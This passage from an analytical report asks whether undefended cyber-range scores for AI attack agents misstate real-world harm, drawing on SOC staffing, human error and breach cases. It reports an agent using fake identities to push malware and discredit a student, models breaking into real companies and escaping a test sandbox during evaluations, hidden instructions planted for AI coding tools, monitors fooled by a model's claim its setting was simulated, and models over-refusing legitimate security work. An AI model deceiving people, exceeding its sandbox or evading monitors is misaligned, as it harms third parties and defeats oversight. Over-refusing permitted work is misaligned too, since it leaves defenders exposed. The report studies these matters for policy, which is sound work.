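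Criminals have had little interest in poor victims until now because attacking them cost more than it earned. In DSIT's survey, the median cost to a business of a cyber crime other than phishing was £250, or about $330. If an attacker earned as much as the typical victim lost, an attacker using GPT-6.2 Astra at $168 a run would have to succeed about half the time to break even. With DeepSeek V4-Pro at $1.19 a run, one success in about 280 attempts would be enough.

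These numbers are rough, because a victim's costs include staff time, which earns the attacker nothing, and a successful extortion may bring in far more than £250. But they show why the price of the weaker models may matter more to small organisations than the abilities of the strongest ones.

A state that wants to steal information or cause disruption does not need to collect a ransom, though it has other limits, such as the number of analysts who can read what it steals. The UK's critical infrastructure, which includes hospitals, power and water, faced 200 cyber attacks linked to hostile states in the first five months of 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*.

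### What unmonitored organisations have to lose

If unmonitored organisations have little worth stealing, many more breaches of them may add only modestly to total harm. The worked example reflects this assumption, since it treats a breach of a monitored organisation as 50 times as harmful as a breach of an unmonitored one.

DSIT's data support a difference in breach costs between smaller and larger businesses, but its size is hard to estimate. Among businesses whose worst breach had a consequence, such as lost money or data, the median cost was almost the same for micro and small businesses (£560) as for medium and large ones (£570). But the most expensive tenth of these breaches cost at least £10,000 for the smaller group and at least £83,600 for the larger, about eight times as much. With a ratio of 8 instead of 50, the static estimate of total harm in the worked example would be about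 1.9 times too high, rather than nearly 3 times.

But only 47 medium and large businesses provided that figure, and DSIT acknowledges that a survey of this size cannot reliably measure rare and very expensive incidents. Those incidents may account for much of the harm. Jaguar Land Rover, the carmaker, reported about £196 million in direct costs from a single attack in 2025, almost 20,000 times the £10,000 cost of a bad breach at a small firm. The sceptics therefore have a strong case that well-resourced targets matter most for total financial harm, and those are the targets against which a static score overestimates success.

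Money lost by the victim is a poor measure of harm for some organisations, though. Charities have less monitoring than businesses, and 22 percent of them hold personal data without protections such as encryption or anonymisation. A thief who publishes a small charity's records mostly harms the people named in them. A hospital or water company may likewise lose little revenue in an attack that seriously harms the people who depend on it.

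Small suppliers are another exception, because they may have access to much larger customers. An intruder could move from a supplier to its customer, much as CISA's red team moved from a federal agency to an outside organisation. A breach might cost a supplier with ten employees and no monitoring a few hundred pounds, but give the attacker a working login to a company that has a SOC. Only 15 percent of UK businesses, and 48 percent of large ones, review the security risks from their immediate suppliers.

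## Security teams with more alerts than they can investigate

A company with a security operations centre (SOC) can still miss an intruder because the warning is waiting behind hundreds of others. The more alerts that arrive in a day, the less attention each one gets, which lowers d, the chance that a detectable action leads to effective intervention.

### From an alert to a response

Monitoring tools collect records of logins, running programs and network traffic from across an organisation, and detection rules raise an alert when those records match a suspicious pattern. An analyst triages each alert, either closing it or escalating it to a more experienced colleague, who investigates which machines and accounts an intruder may have reached. The team can then contain the intrusion, for example by isolating the affected machines, but someone with enough authority has to approve this first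 because disconnecting a server might also stop the company from taking orders. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) gives US federal agencies a standard version of this process, which continues through repair and recovery.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody may ever look again at an alert wrongly closed at triage, whereas an analyst who escalates a harmless alert only wastes time. Most alerts are harmless, and many come from rules that worked as intended but matched legitimate activity, such as a midnight backup.

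In a survey of 250 security professionals for Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, alerts waited an average of 55 minutes before an analyst picked them up, and a thorough investigation took another 75. The medians were 23 and about 45 minutes, so a minority of slow teams raise the averages. Prophet Security sells AI for this work, so it has an interest in making the delays look long. Even with these average delays, analysts would finish investigating in about two hours, which would usually be soon enough, since GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five. The greater danger comes from alerts that wait much longer than average or that nobody picks up at all.

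### Investigation as a queue

Suppose a security team has six analysts on duty and each alert takes one of them 20 minutes. Together they can clear 18 alerts an hour. The team keeps up if 12 arrive each hour, but if 24 arrive, the backlog grows by 6 an hour. After ten hours, 60 alerts are waiting, and a new one will wait 3 hours and 20 minutes if the analysts take them in order of arrival.

Waits become long even before the team reaches its limit, because alerts arrive in bunches and some take longer than others. A standard formula from queueing theory, which assumes random arrivals and variable handling times, gives these averages for the first three rows:

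| Alerts per hour | Wait before an analyst starts |
|---|---|
| 12 | 3 minutes |
| 16 | 21 minutes |
| 17 | 51 minutes |
| 24 | 3 hours 20 minutes after ten hours, and still growing |

At 24 alerts an hour, the wait grows by 20 minutes every hour. After about 46 hours, the wait would be longer than GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy, which was 15.4 hours. An agent that triggered its first alert then could finish the attack before anyone opened that alert.

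Suppose that 12 harmless alerts arrive each hour and every intrusion by an AI agent adds 4 more. With one intrusion under way, the team gets 16 alerts an hour and keeps up. With three, it gets 24 and falls steadily behind. Each intruder then has a better chance than it would alone, even though the agent, the network and the analysts are the same. The attackers don't need to coordinate or know about each other for this to happen.

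Real teams reduce this effect by investigating the most serious alerts first and grouping related ones, so that one investigation can settle many. They also ignore some alerts. A team that can handle only 18 of 24 has to skip a quarter. If it skipped them at random, there would be less than a 2 percent chance that it would skip all three alerts from an intrusion that raised three. But analysts tend to skip the kinds of alert that have usually been false alarms, so an intruder who sets off only those may never be investigated.

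Overload also links the number of attempts to the success rate, though the formula for total harm treats them as separate. In the earlier invented example, a tenfold rise in attempts made the static estimate of total harm 3.5 times too low. If the extra attacks also kept analysts so busy that d fell from 3 to 1 percent, the estimate would be about 7 times too low.

### How much attention a test should assume

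A range without defenders sets d to zero. A range where a fresh team watches a single attack makes the opposite mistake, because it gives the defenders more time for that attack than a real SOC could. The AI defenders in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* faced one attacker and had no ordinary business activity to check. Prinos and Brush clear old alerts between experiments, which also removes any backlog.

A more realistic test would send the defenders a normal day's harmless alerts and run several attacks at once, some at night. Testers could then report the defended success rate at several workloads. As the workload rises, that rate should climb towards the static score. For an organisation with a badly overloaded security team, a test with no defenders might therefore be more accurate than one with attentive defenders.

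Many companies rely on specialist firms to investigate and contain serious breaches, and these firms have queues, just as in-house security teams do. In a Reuters survey of 16 cyber incident response, technology and insurance firms, most reported sharply more breaches in October 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). On 29 October alone, the Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. Palo Alto Networks, a large American security company, described an acute shortage of capacity across the industry.

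Firms' experiences varied. Sophos and Huntress handled no more incidents than a year earlier, although Sophos billed 23 percent more hours. Rapid7 had 41 percent more incidents but no rise in severe ones. Firms that sell incident response also benefit if customers believe help is scarce. Still, turning away paying customers is fairly strong evidence that a firm is at capacity.

Attackers can have backlogs too. When one American victim tried to pay a ransom, the gang replied, "We are too busy currently", and asked the victim to wait. At least one gang, then, seems to face the limit on how many victims it can extort that the previous section treated as hypothetical.

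### How many alerts go uninvestigated

In surveys, SOCs report leaving many alerts uninvestigated, but the share varies. Prophet Security's respondents left 28 percent uninvestigated on average, close to the quarter that the invented team has to skip. TechSpective's *Your SOC is investigating less than half its alerts every day* (2026) describes a survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which the share was over half. Crogl, which sells an AI platform for security teams, commissioned that survey. The figures may also differ because a company can count every automatic warning as an alert or only those that reach a person.

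SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which had a commercial sponsor, calculates that a mid-sized organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts to spend ten minutes on each. The arithmetic is right, but few organisations could employ that many analysts. SANS, which trains security professionals, also surveys security operations centre (SOC) staff each year, and its *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) gives the most common size of a fully staffed SOC as 2 to 10 people. Analysts must therefore leave most alerts to software or give them only a quick look.

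Security teams try to skip the least important alerts, so the share of alerts they leave uninvestigated is a poor guide to the share of intrusions they miss. Intezer's *Alert fatigue is costing you* reports that nearly 1 percent of confirmed incidents began with an alert labelled low-severity or informational. The other 99 percent or so began with a more serious alert, so sorting by severity seems to work well when analysts have time to investigate the serious ones. Intezer, a security vendor, presents the 1 percent as alarming and estimates that it amounts to about 50 real threats a year at a typical organisation.

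Sorting still misses some alerts that matter. In Prophet Security's survey, 60 percent of respondents said that an alert their team had not investigated later proved to matter, for example because it put customer data at risk, and 34 percent said this had happened at least three times in a year. The error rate per alert could still be low, because these percentages count respondents, not alerts, and a large organisation may get hundreds of thousands of alerts a year.

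False alarms are even harder to count. *CORTEX* (2025) cites industry reports from 2022 and 2023 in which 40 to 45 percent of alerts were false positives. That is much lower than the share of alerts that turn out to be harmless, probably because an alert that correctly flags an unusual but legitimate login isn't counted as a false positive. The share of harmless alerts matters more for an analyst's workload, since false positives and correct but harmless alerts both take time to check.

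### Staffing at night

In Crowley's 2025 survey, 79 percent of SOCs operated around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty takes more than four full-time employees. A team of ten working 40 hours each can have two or three people on duty at a time, before accounting for holidays and sickness. These figures describe only organisations that have a SOC.

*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that some SOCs pay an outside company to monitor their systems at night, or to triage alerts first and pass on the suspicious ones. This fills the staffing gap but adds a handover, and the response may still have to wait for someone at the SOC's own company to wake up.

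### Warnings that nobody acted on in time

The best evidence of the harm such delays can cause comes from official investigations. In March 2023 an employee of Capita, a large British outsourcing company, unintentionally downloaded a malicious file. Capita's tools raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes and took some automatic action, but the company did not quarantine the device for 58 hours, against a target of one hour. The attacker stole nearly a terabyte of data a week after the download, then deployed ransomware. The breach affected 6.6 million people, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined Capita £14 million (ICO, *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people*, 2025).

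The UK's Information Commissioner's Office found that Capita's security operations centre was understaffed and had fallen well short of its target response times for at least six months. According to Ropes & Gray's *UK's ICO issues a £14 million fine for poor data security*, the centre often had one analyst per shift, and isolating the compromised device within four hours would probably have prevented the later damage. Capita quarantined it too late to stop the attack.

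CISA investigated a similar failure at a large US federal agency. Intruders broke in on 11 July 2024 through a known flaw in GeoServer, a program for sharing map data. Four days later, endpoint protection on the server detected one of their tools, but nobody noticed the alert. The intruders scanned the network extensively and guessed passwords until 31 July, when further alerts led the agency's security team to isolate a database server. So even intruders as noisy as today's AI agents had almost three weeks inside the network.

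The delays continued after the agency contained the intrusion and asked CISA to investigate. The agency's response plan had no procedure for giving outsiders access, so CISA could not examine all the logs at first. CISA also had to wait for the agency's change-control board before installing its own monitoring software. Having more analysts to read alerts would not have shortened that wait.

Both cases show that an early alert may achieve nothing, but they can't show how often this happens. Regulators and government investigators study breaches, and an intrusion that an analyst stops quickly rarely leads to a public report.

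### AI that triages alerts

Defenders can also use AI to work through the queue of alerts. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces a joint article with the NCSC, includes better threat detection among the ways AI could help defenders. If a model could triage each alert in minutes at any hour, a rise in attacks would be less likely to overwhelm analysts.

Tsegai and colleagues tested this on 1,247 alerts from a recording of a four-day attack on a company network. Of these, 225 came from the attack and 1,022 were harmless. The researchers tried five common ways of organising a model's reasoning, all with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Each system received one alert at a time and could search the surrounding records before closing or escalating it. The five systems wrongly closed between 40.4 and 70.2 percent of the attack alerts.

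The models often treated a search that found nothing as evidence that nothing was wrong. One approach, which chose each search based on the last result, closed 99 percent of attack alerts when its searches returned no records and 30 percent when at least one returned something. Asking a model to review its own decision led to more errors. In one version, the review corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct decisions into errors.

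The researchers then built AIDA, a system that splits the work between several AI agents. One gathers evidence and proposes a decision, another challenges it, and a third decides, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed only 3.1 percent of the attack alerts and sent 18.4 percent of all alerts to human analysts. A small open-weight model, Qwen3.5 9B, did almost as well in the same setup, so the improvement did not depend on an expensive model.

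The reported scores imply that AIDA escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. At that rate, the invented team that gets 24 alerts an hour, nearly all harmless, would have to look at fewer than one an hour and would no longer have a queue.

But the sample was unusually easy to sort. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so a system that escalated only the alerts from those two rules would have done better than AIDA. On a real network, broken links and ordinary visitors cause such errors too. Nearly all the attack alerts came from scanning, and only two came from an intruder gaining higher privileges. The experiment shows that how a model gathers evidence matters a great deal, but it gives little idea of how many serious intrusions AIDA would catch.

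*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) offers even weaker evidence. It concludes that AI triage can reduce missed attacks without adding false alarms, based on a test of six made-up alerts. The agent got all six right, but an agent that was right only 61 percent of the time would also get a perfect score in about one in 20 such tests.

Faster AI can also shift the backlog to the people who check its output. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which nine public bodies used AI to search their published code for weaknesses. They spent £13,000 on tokens and made 407 findings, but the agents produced possible weaknesses far faster than people could check them. The task was different from alert triage, but a security team would have the same problem if its AI escalated more alerts than its analysts could investigate.

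Many security operations centers have not yet made AI part of their routine work. In Crowley's 2026 survey of 444 security staff, 79 percent used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36 percent had made them part of a defined workflow.

### Chismon's argument about defence

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". His post, NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, starts by observing that an attacker's problems are mostly technical. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) summarises the argument that an attacker's AI gets a clear signal when an exploit works and can try again when it doesn't. Defenders often have no such signal. They also work on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption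 they were trying to prevent, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for the result.

Triage also lacks a clear signal. If an AI system wrongly closes an alert, it gets no feedback, and the company may learn of the mistake only weeks later or not at all. The models that treated an empty search as a sign of safety had this problem. The danger to live systems matters less in triage, because closing or escalating an alert changes nothing on the network. AI could therefore shorten the wait for a first look even if people still had to approve every response. Defenders would then be slowed mainly by waiting for approval, which an attacker's agent would not need.

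In his post, Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence, and judging each automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The NCSC is also planning a national system called Cyber Shield. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, its AI agents would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Computer Weekly reports that they might do so without human intervention. But Chismon says that making autonomous defence safe enough to deploy is still an unsolved problem.

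But software can already take some actions without a person weighing each one. In Prinos and Brush's tests, Microsoft's commercial software locked accounts and isolated machines automatically. By Chismon's criteria, isolating one employee's laptop is a good candidate for automation because it affects one person and is easy to undo, while shutting down a server that runs a hospital's records is a very poor one. Automation is therefore safest early in an intrusion, before the attacker reaches anything critical. Capita's attacker started on a single employee's device, and the company had about four hours to isolate it.

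## Openings created by defenders and ordinary users

Acting quickly helps defenders only if they take the right action. On the enterprise network in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the AI defender that noticed the attacker sooner lost almost twice as many machines as the slower one.

A static range leaves out ways that people can help an intruder. Defenders may respond wrongly. Administrators and other staff may leave passwords where an intruder can find them, or believe an impostor. Security tools can also become a way in, because they need wide access to the machines they protect. If such openings are common enough, a test without people could underestimate the danger, even for a company with a security team.

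### The defender that locked itself out

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the smaller AI defender, alias2-mini, used its half-hour head start to remove the hidden accounts and malicious software left by a simulated earlier intruder. The larger defender, Opus 4.6, never removed them. Alias2-mini then detected the new attacker after about 20 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took about two hours. The researchers call this ten times faster, but by their own figures it was about six times faster.

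The detection may have been less useful than it sounds, because the defender, alias2-mini, may have cut off some of its own monitoring. It blocked suspicious connections from one part of the network, and the researchers list the effect as blocking monitoring agents, the programs on each computer that send records to the central monitoring system.

After that, little of what the defender did hindered the attacker. The defender split the work among 66 parallel agents, but none of them changed the domain passwords, replaced the factory passwords on the monitoring tools or secured a Windows machine. The attacker guessed the outer firewall's password within 15 minutes. It then reached the monitoring system's database, which required no login, and found a domain administrator's password in its records. After 1 hour and 44 minutes, the attacker copied the password hashes of every account in the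 domain.

At hour four, one of alias2-mini's agents switched off password logins on the defender's machine without installing the digital key that would replace them. The defender could do nothing for the rest of the exercise. The attacker finished with 11 of 13 machines after 4 hours and 45 minutes. It had also taken 11 machines when there was no defender, in 4 hours and 11 minutes.

The lockout probably made little difference, since the domain was compromised more than two hours before it and the run ended 45 minutes after it. The unchanged passwords mattered far more. This was also a single run, and alias2-mini used instructions written for Opus 4.6.

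The attacker did as well against this defender as it had alone, so the static score was about right. The Opus 4.6 defender came closer to creating a real opening, because its own commands left a new password in the monitoring logs and the attacker used it to take over the domain. But this only restored access that the defender had just taken away, and the attacker still ended with 6 machines instead of 11.

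Balassone and colleagues saw similar mistakes in their experiments on the same ranges. Some defenders ran scripts that left readable passwords in temporary folders. Others wrote firewall rules that let the attacker's traffic through, or applied the rules to the wrong network connection. Without undefended runs for comparison, nobody can tell whether any of these mistakes let an attacker do better than it would have with no defender present.

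### When openings can outweigh defence

Suppose that defenders stop a share k of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and that people's mistakes rescue a share h of the attacks that would otherwise have failed. With a static score of s:

success rate with people present = s(1 − k) + (1 − s)h

Counting defenders and ordinary users raises the estimated success rate above the static score, s, only if (1 − s)h is greater than sk. Here k is the share of otherwise successful attacks that defenders stop, and h is the share of otherwise failed attacks that succeed because of someone's mistake. If k is 5 percent and s is 0.9, h must be more than 45 percent. If s is 0.1 and k is the same, an h of just over half a percent is enough.

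Openings created by defenders and users matter most on networks that an agent usually fails to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, so careless employees could not have raised its score. GPT-5.6 Sol solved it in none. Zero Energy had no real users, and the weaker model might have done better with someone to phish.

### Incomplete clean-ups and costly responses

Human defenders make comparable mistakes. In March 2014, the US Office of Personnel Management, which holds records on federal employees, learned that it had an intruder. It watched the intruder for about two months, then expelled them in one coordinated clean-up. The clean-up missed a second intruder, who had entered earlier in May with a contractor's login and went on to steal background-check records on 21.5 million people. Staff of the House of Representatives' oversight committee give this account in *The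 OPM Data Breach* (2016).

A static range doesn't include a clean-up, so it can't show one failing. Its score would still have been a fair guide to the second intruder's chances, because nobody disturbed that intruder. But the harm came partly from the agency's belief that it had dealt with the problem, and an attacker's success rate can't measure that.

Defensive action can also do damage. In May 2021, Ireland's health service switched off all its IT systems to contain a ransomware attack, and hospitals went back to pen and paper, according to PwC's independent review for the service's board. The shutdown may well have been the right decision, but it added to the disruption. In July 2024, a faulty update to endpoint protection from CrowdStrike, an American security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate, with no attacker involved. CISA warned the same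 day that criminals were exploiting the confusion for phishing.

A static range would miss both outages. They mostly affect the harm from an attack or the cost of defence and leave the attacker's success rate unchanged, though the phishing shows that an outage can also create openings. Dave Chismon of the NCSC wrote, in the post that Martin summarised, that some board members would see little difference between an outage caused by their own defenders and one caused by an attacker.

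Ordinary users can undo a defender's correct response. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, the simulated users turned machines back on after the automated defender had shut them down. The researchers describe these users as one of the biggest threats to the network's security, ahead of the attacker. The researchers thought real staff with poor security training might behave similarly, but they eventually disabled this behaviour in the simulation. A range with defenders but no users would make shutting down a machine look more effective than it is.

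### Staff who believe an impostor

An attacker can avoid many technical defences by asking a person for access. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major incidents, reported in 2023 that Lapsus$ and similar hacking groups phoned help desks, posed as employees and persuaded staff to reset those employees' login details. A static range has no help desk. Testers could add one played by a language model, but the result would depend heavily on how easy they made it to fool.

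Leaving out ordinary users can lower an attacker's score, as happened on the military network in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. In the run against alias2-mini, the attacker sent 21 phishing emails designed to exploit a flaw in the network's webmail. Nobody was there to open them, and the attacker took over no machines. The emails might have failed against real staff too, but without users they could not work.

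AISI's tests in July 2026 unintentionally gave one model a chance to deceive real people. In the runs where agents acted outside the test, AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and used several fake identities it had created to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused the code. AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone.

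### Models that reached real systems in summer 2026

Companies disclosed several other cases that summer in which models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during evaluations. Martin reports that most of the models got in by basic means, including exposed credentials.

Many of the cases came from tests that Irregular ran for AI companies. In one scenario, a model had to help a malicious employee steal data from a fictional company. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company's name matched a real domain, which some models attacked because the test machines had internet access. Semafor reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests.

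Google, one of the few AI labs that had not yet disclosed a security lapse, confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). The model guessed passwords in one run and used login details it found in public repositories in two others (Xinhua, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, 2026).

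Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins by three Claude models, which exploited weak passwords and services that required no login. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company, partly by reading credentials from a debugging page open to the internet. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in test records its first search had missed.

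These cases are good evidence that real organisations make the mistakes that a clean test network leaves out, but weak evidence of how many do. Irregular counts its customers' disclosures as one underlying issue, and the domain with the matching name was easy for most of the leading models to exploit because it lacked several common security practices. Several disclosures may therefore partly describe the same weak target. The research model's victim was the one it managed to break into after scanning thousands of others.

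Testers could have put most of these openings into a static range, since a weak password can be exploited without a user present. Zero Energy had no deliberately planted weakness of this kind, so its results provide little evidence of how easily the same agents would get into an organisation with many.

### Security tools and AI assistants as targets

In the third of the July incidents, a security company's scanner let the attacker in. Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The scanner, which routinely installed PyPI packages to check them for malware, ran the package's hidden code. That code sent out the company's credentials, and the model used them to reach more of the company's systems.

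This is the clearest case of a defence creating an opening. The model had no information about the company and reached it only because the company was looking for malware. A static range would not normally reproduce this, because nothing in it fetches and runs new software on its own.

Monitoring tools are a more familiar target. On the professional ranges in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attacker used them to attack the network in three of four experiments. Once it controlled a tool that could run commands on every computer, it no longer needed to break into each one separately. But the attacker also used monitoring tools this way on the enterprise network when no defender was present, so a static range can reveal this weakness if it includes the tools and their login settings.

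AI assistants create a different risk because attackers can influence the text they read. In the AISI incident, an agent planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools to find and follow. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic later tested AI monitors that look for dangerous behaviour in a model's written reasoning. These monitors would have missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated the claim as true.

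A company's security team would not normally see an intruder's reasoning. But alerts and logs can contain text the intruder chose, such as file names, so an AI system that triages them may have a similar weakness. To measure how much this helps an attacker, researchers would need a cyber range where an AI system reads the logs and acts on them.

An AI defender can also fail without any manipulation. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that language models refused 43.8 percent of legitimate requests for help securing systems and 34.3 percent of those for help analysing malware. A person can rephrase the request or do the work by hand, but an autonomous agent might leave the system exposed and still report that the task was complete. This silent failure is a prediction, since the study tested requests from people. Attackers can avoid the problem by choosing a model that doesn't refuse.

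### People who notice and networks that get in the way

People also stop attacks that no automatic tool has caught. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that, in the AISI case, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the maintainer that the proposed code contained malware. The agent responded by using a fake account to discredit the student, but the people it tried to deceive prevented this from working. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

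In July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an intrusion that used much more than weak passwords. OpenAI traced it to its own models that it had been testing, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. By then the models had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, so the defence limited the attack but did not prevent it.

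The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July and involved 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). This fits the idea that old systems, dead ends and undocumented habits make a network in daily use hard to navigate. But most of an agent's guesses may also fail on a test network, and without a comparable count from one, the figure doesn't show how much harder the real network was. The agents still found a route, although their failures gave the defenders thousands of extra chances to notice the attack.

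Some ranges also contain more mistakes than many real networks. The enterprise range had so many default and reused passwords that the attacker didn't need to exploit any software flaws, and its domain stored account passwords in a form that an intruder could recover. AISI deliberately built a weak path into The Last Ones. Scores from such ranges already reflect administrators' mistakes, perhaps too many of them, so raising the scores to allow for human error would count those mistakes twice.

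There is very little evidence that defenders' wrong responses make an attacker more successful than having no defenders at all. In the paired runs in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attacker did about as well against the worst defenders as it did with none. Defenders' mistakes are a good reason to discount a static score less, but so far they give little reason to raise it. The scanner shows that a defence can let an attacker in, but it is one case, and nobody has counted the attacks that similar scanners stop.

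The case that leaving people out deflates estimates is stronger for administrators and other staff, at least when the test network is as clean as Zero Energy. The summer incidents and the help-desk cases show routes into real organisations that such a network lacks. It is still unknown how much these routes would raise an agent's success rate, because none of these experiments ran the same attack on the same network with and without users.

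## Which error matters more for policy decisions

Governments and AI companies can't wait for those experiments because they are already deciding who may use a model, which networks to protect first and what to tell businesses. They rely on static scores to make these decisions, and nobody can yet correct those scores to account for the missing defenders.

Accounting for defenders sometimes wouldn't change the decision. Suppose a water company can spend £2 million on protection that would prevent a £100 million breach, and an AI agent is certain to attack it once. The protection is worth buying if the attack has more than a 2 percent chance of success. In the earlier invented example, both the static score of 0.9 and the defended success rate of 0.27 are far above that. The company should decline the protection only if its security team has more than a 9 percent chance of stopping the agent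 at each of 40 detectable actions.

An error in a static score therefore matters most when correcting it would move the estimate across the threshold for action.

### Releasing a model

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm it would add to what attackers can already do. The model may add little against weakly protected targets, because older models can already break in. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that novices can exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if not now. A better model adds most where older ones fail, as on Zero Energy, where the success rate rose from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100 percent with the two Astra models.

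But networks as well protected as Zero Energy are also the most likely to have a security team. With 40 detectable actions and a 3 percent chance of intervention at each, the success rate would rise from zero to about 30 percent. The static scores would overstate this increase more than threefold, though the increase would still be concerning.

AISI's tests also left out the supplier as a defender. A company that hosts its own model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. An attacker who made ten independent attempts against Astra would still have about a 59 percent chance of getting through at least once, so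 protection depends heavily on whether OpenAI notices the failed attempts and closes the account.

These protections can also get worse from one model to the next. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted what the GPT-6.2 models refuse after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks fall.

A static score probably overstates the harm that releasing a hosted model with working safeguards would add. It may well understate the added harm for an open-weight model, because nobody can limit the number of attempts and the developer can't take the model back.

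### Restricting access to vetted users

Vetting keeps a model from some attackers and some defenders. A company considering it needs to compare the harm the excluded attackers would have done with the harm the excluded defenders would have prevented. A static score helps estimate only the first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, says that firms must weigh the benefits their models offer to defenders, since many cyber capabilities help both attackers and defenders.

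Suppose an estimate based on a static score shows vetting preventing 10 units of harm a month, while vetting also delays security work that would have prevented 4. Vetting looks clearly worthwhile, but if the score is three times too high because it leaves out defenders, vetting prevents only 3.3 units and does more harm than good. Including defenders would therefore change the decision, though a large rise in attempts could make vetting worthwhile again.

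OpenAI accepted some of this downside with GPT-6 Astra. It planned to give the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers first, and then to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. It expected the safeguards to be more disruptive at launch than it ultimately intended, and warned that they might slow or stop legitimate work, including some not directly related to security. According to Thesis9, the version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals is again only for approved security users, and OpenAI still monitors what they do.

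Restrictions also lose value over time. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC expects open models to reach a comparable level of cyber ability during 2027. Once attackers can download such a model, vetting the users of a hosted one prevents much less harm, but any flaws that defenders have already fixed stay fixed.

The benefit of vetting therefore depends largely on what the vetted users do with their head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a previously unknown flaw that the model found in a widely used database system, which let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Irregular is reporting such flaws to the people who can fix them. A vetting programme that admits software makers quickly can protect many organisations that would never qualify for access, provided they install the updates. If the programme keeps most defenders waiting, they will fix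 far fewer flaws in the same months.

### Protecting critical infrastructure

A government may worry that an attacker will break into at least one of its water companies or shut down many power companies at once. Leaving out defenders affects estimates of these two risks very differently.

Suppose an agent attacks 20 operators once each, and the outcomes are independent. It is practically certain to get into at least one if its success rate is 0.9, and it still has a 99.8 percent chance if the rate is 0.27. Getting into all 20, as in the earlier power-grid example, is unlikely at the higher rate and practically impossible at the lower one. A static score is therefore good enough for predicting that some operator will be breached, but very poor for predicting a national blackout.

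Real outcomes would not be independent. The first operator to detect the attack could warn the others, which would lower their risk. Or all 20 might share a supplier, so one stolen login could open every network. Getting in is also easier than causing an outage. The agents on Zero Energy only had to obtain a password hash, not shut down a machine without being able to test the result first.

Static ranges are also useful as stress tests, and for this purpose the lack of defenders is not a flaw. Capita took 58 hours to quarantine a device after a high-priority alert, and an infrastructure operator should want to know how far an intruder would get if its own team were as slow. An undefended run on a good copy of the network would help answer that. The operator could use the result to decide where to divide the network, which backups to keep offline and which equipment staff must be able to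 run by hand.

NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years. It says "tech on the cheap" has left organisations exposed, and calls for urgent investment in resilience. Much of that investment would also help against human attackers and ordinary equipment failures, so it can be worthwhile even if estimates of AI cyber danger are much too high.

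### Advising small organisations

An adviser to small organisations mainly needs to know how well an agent would attack an unmonitored network. Leaving out defenders causes little error in that estimate. A mismatch between the range and the business may cause far more, since Zero Energy looks nothing like a dental practice with six computers.

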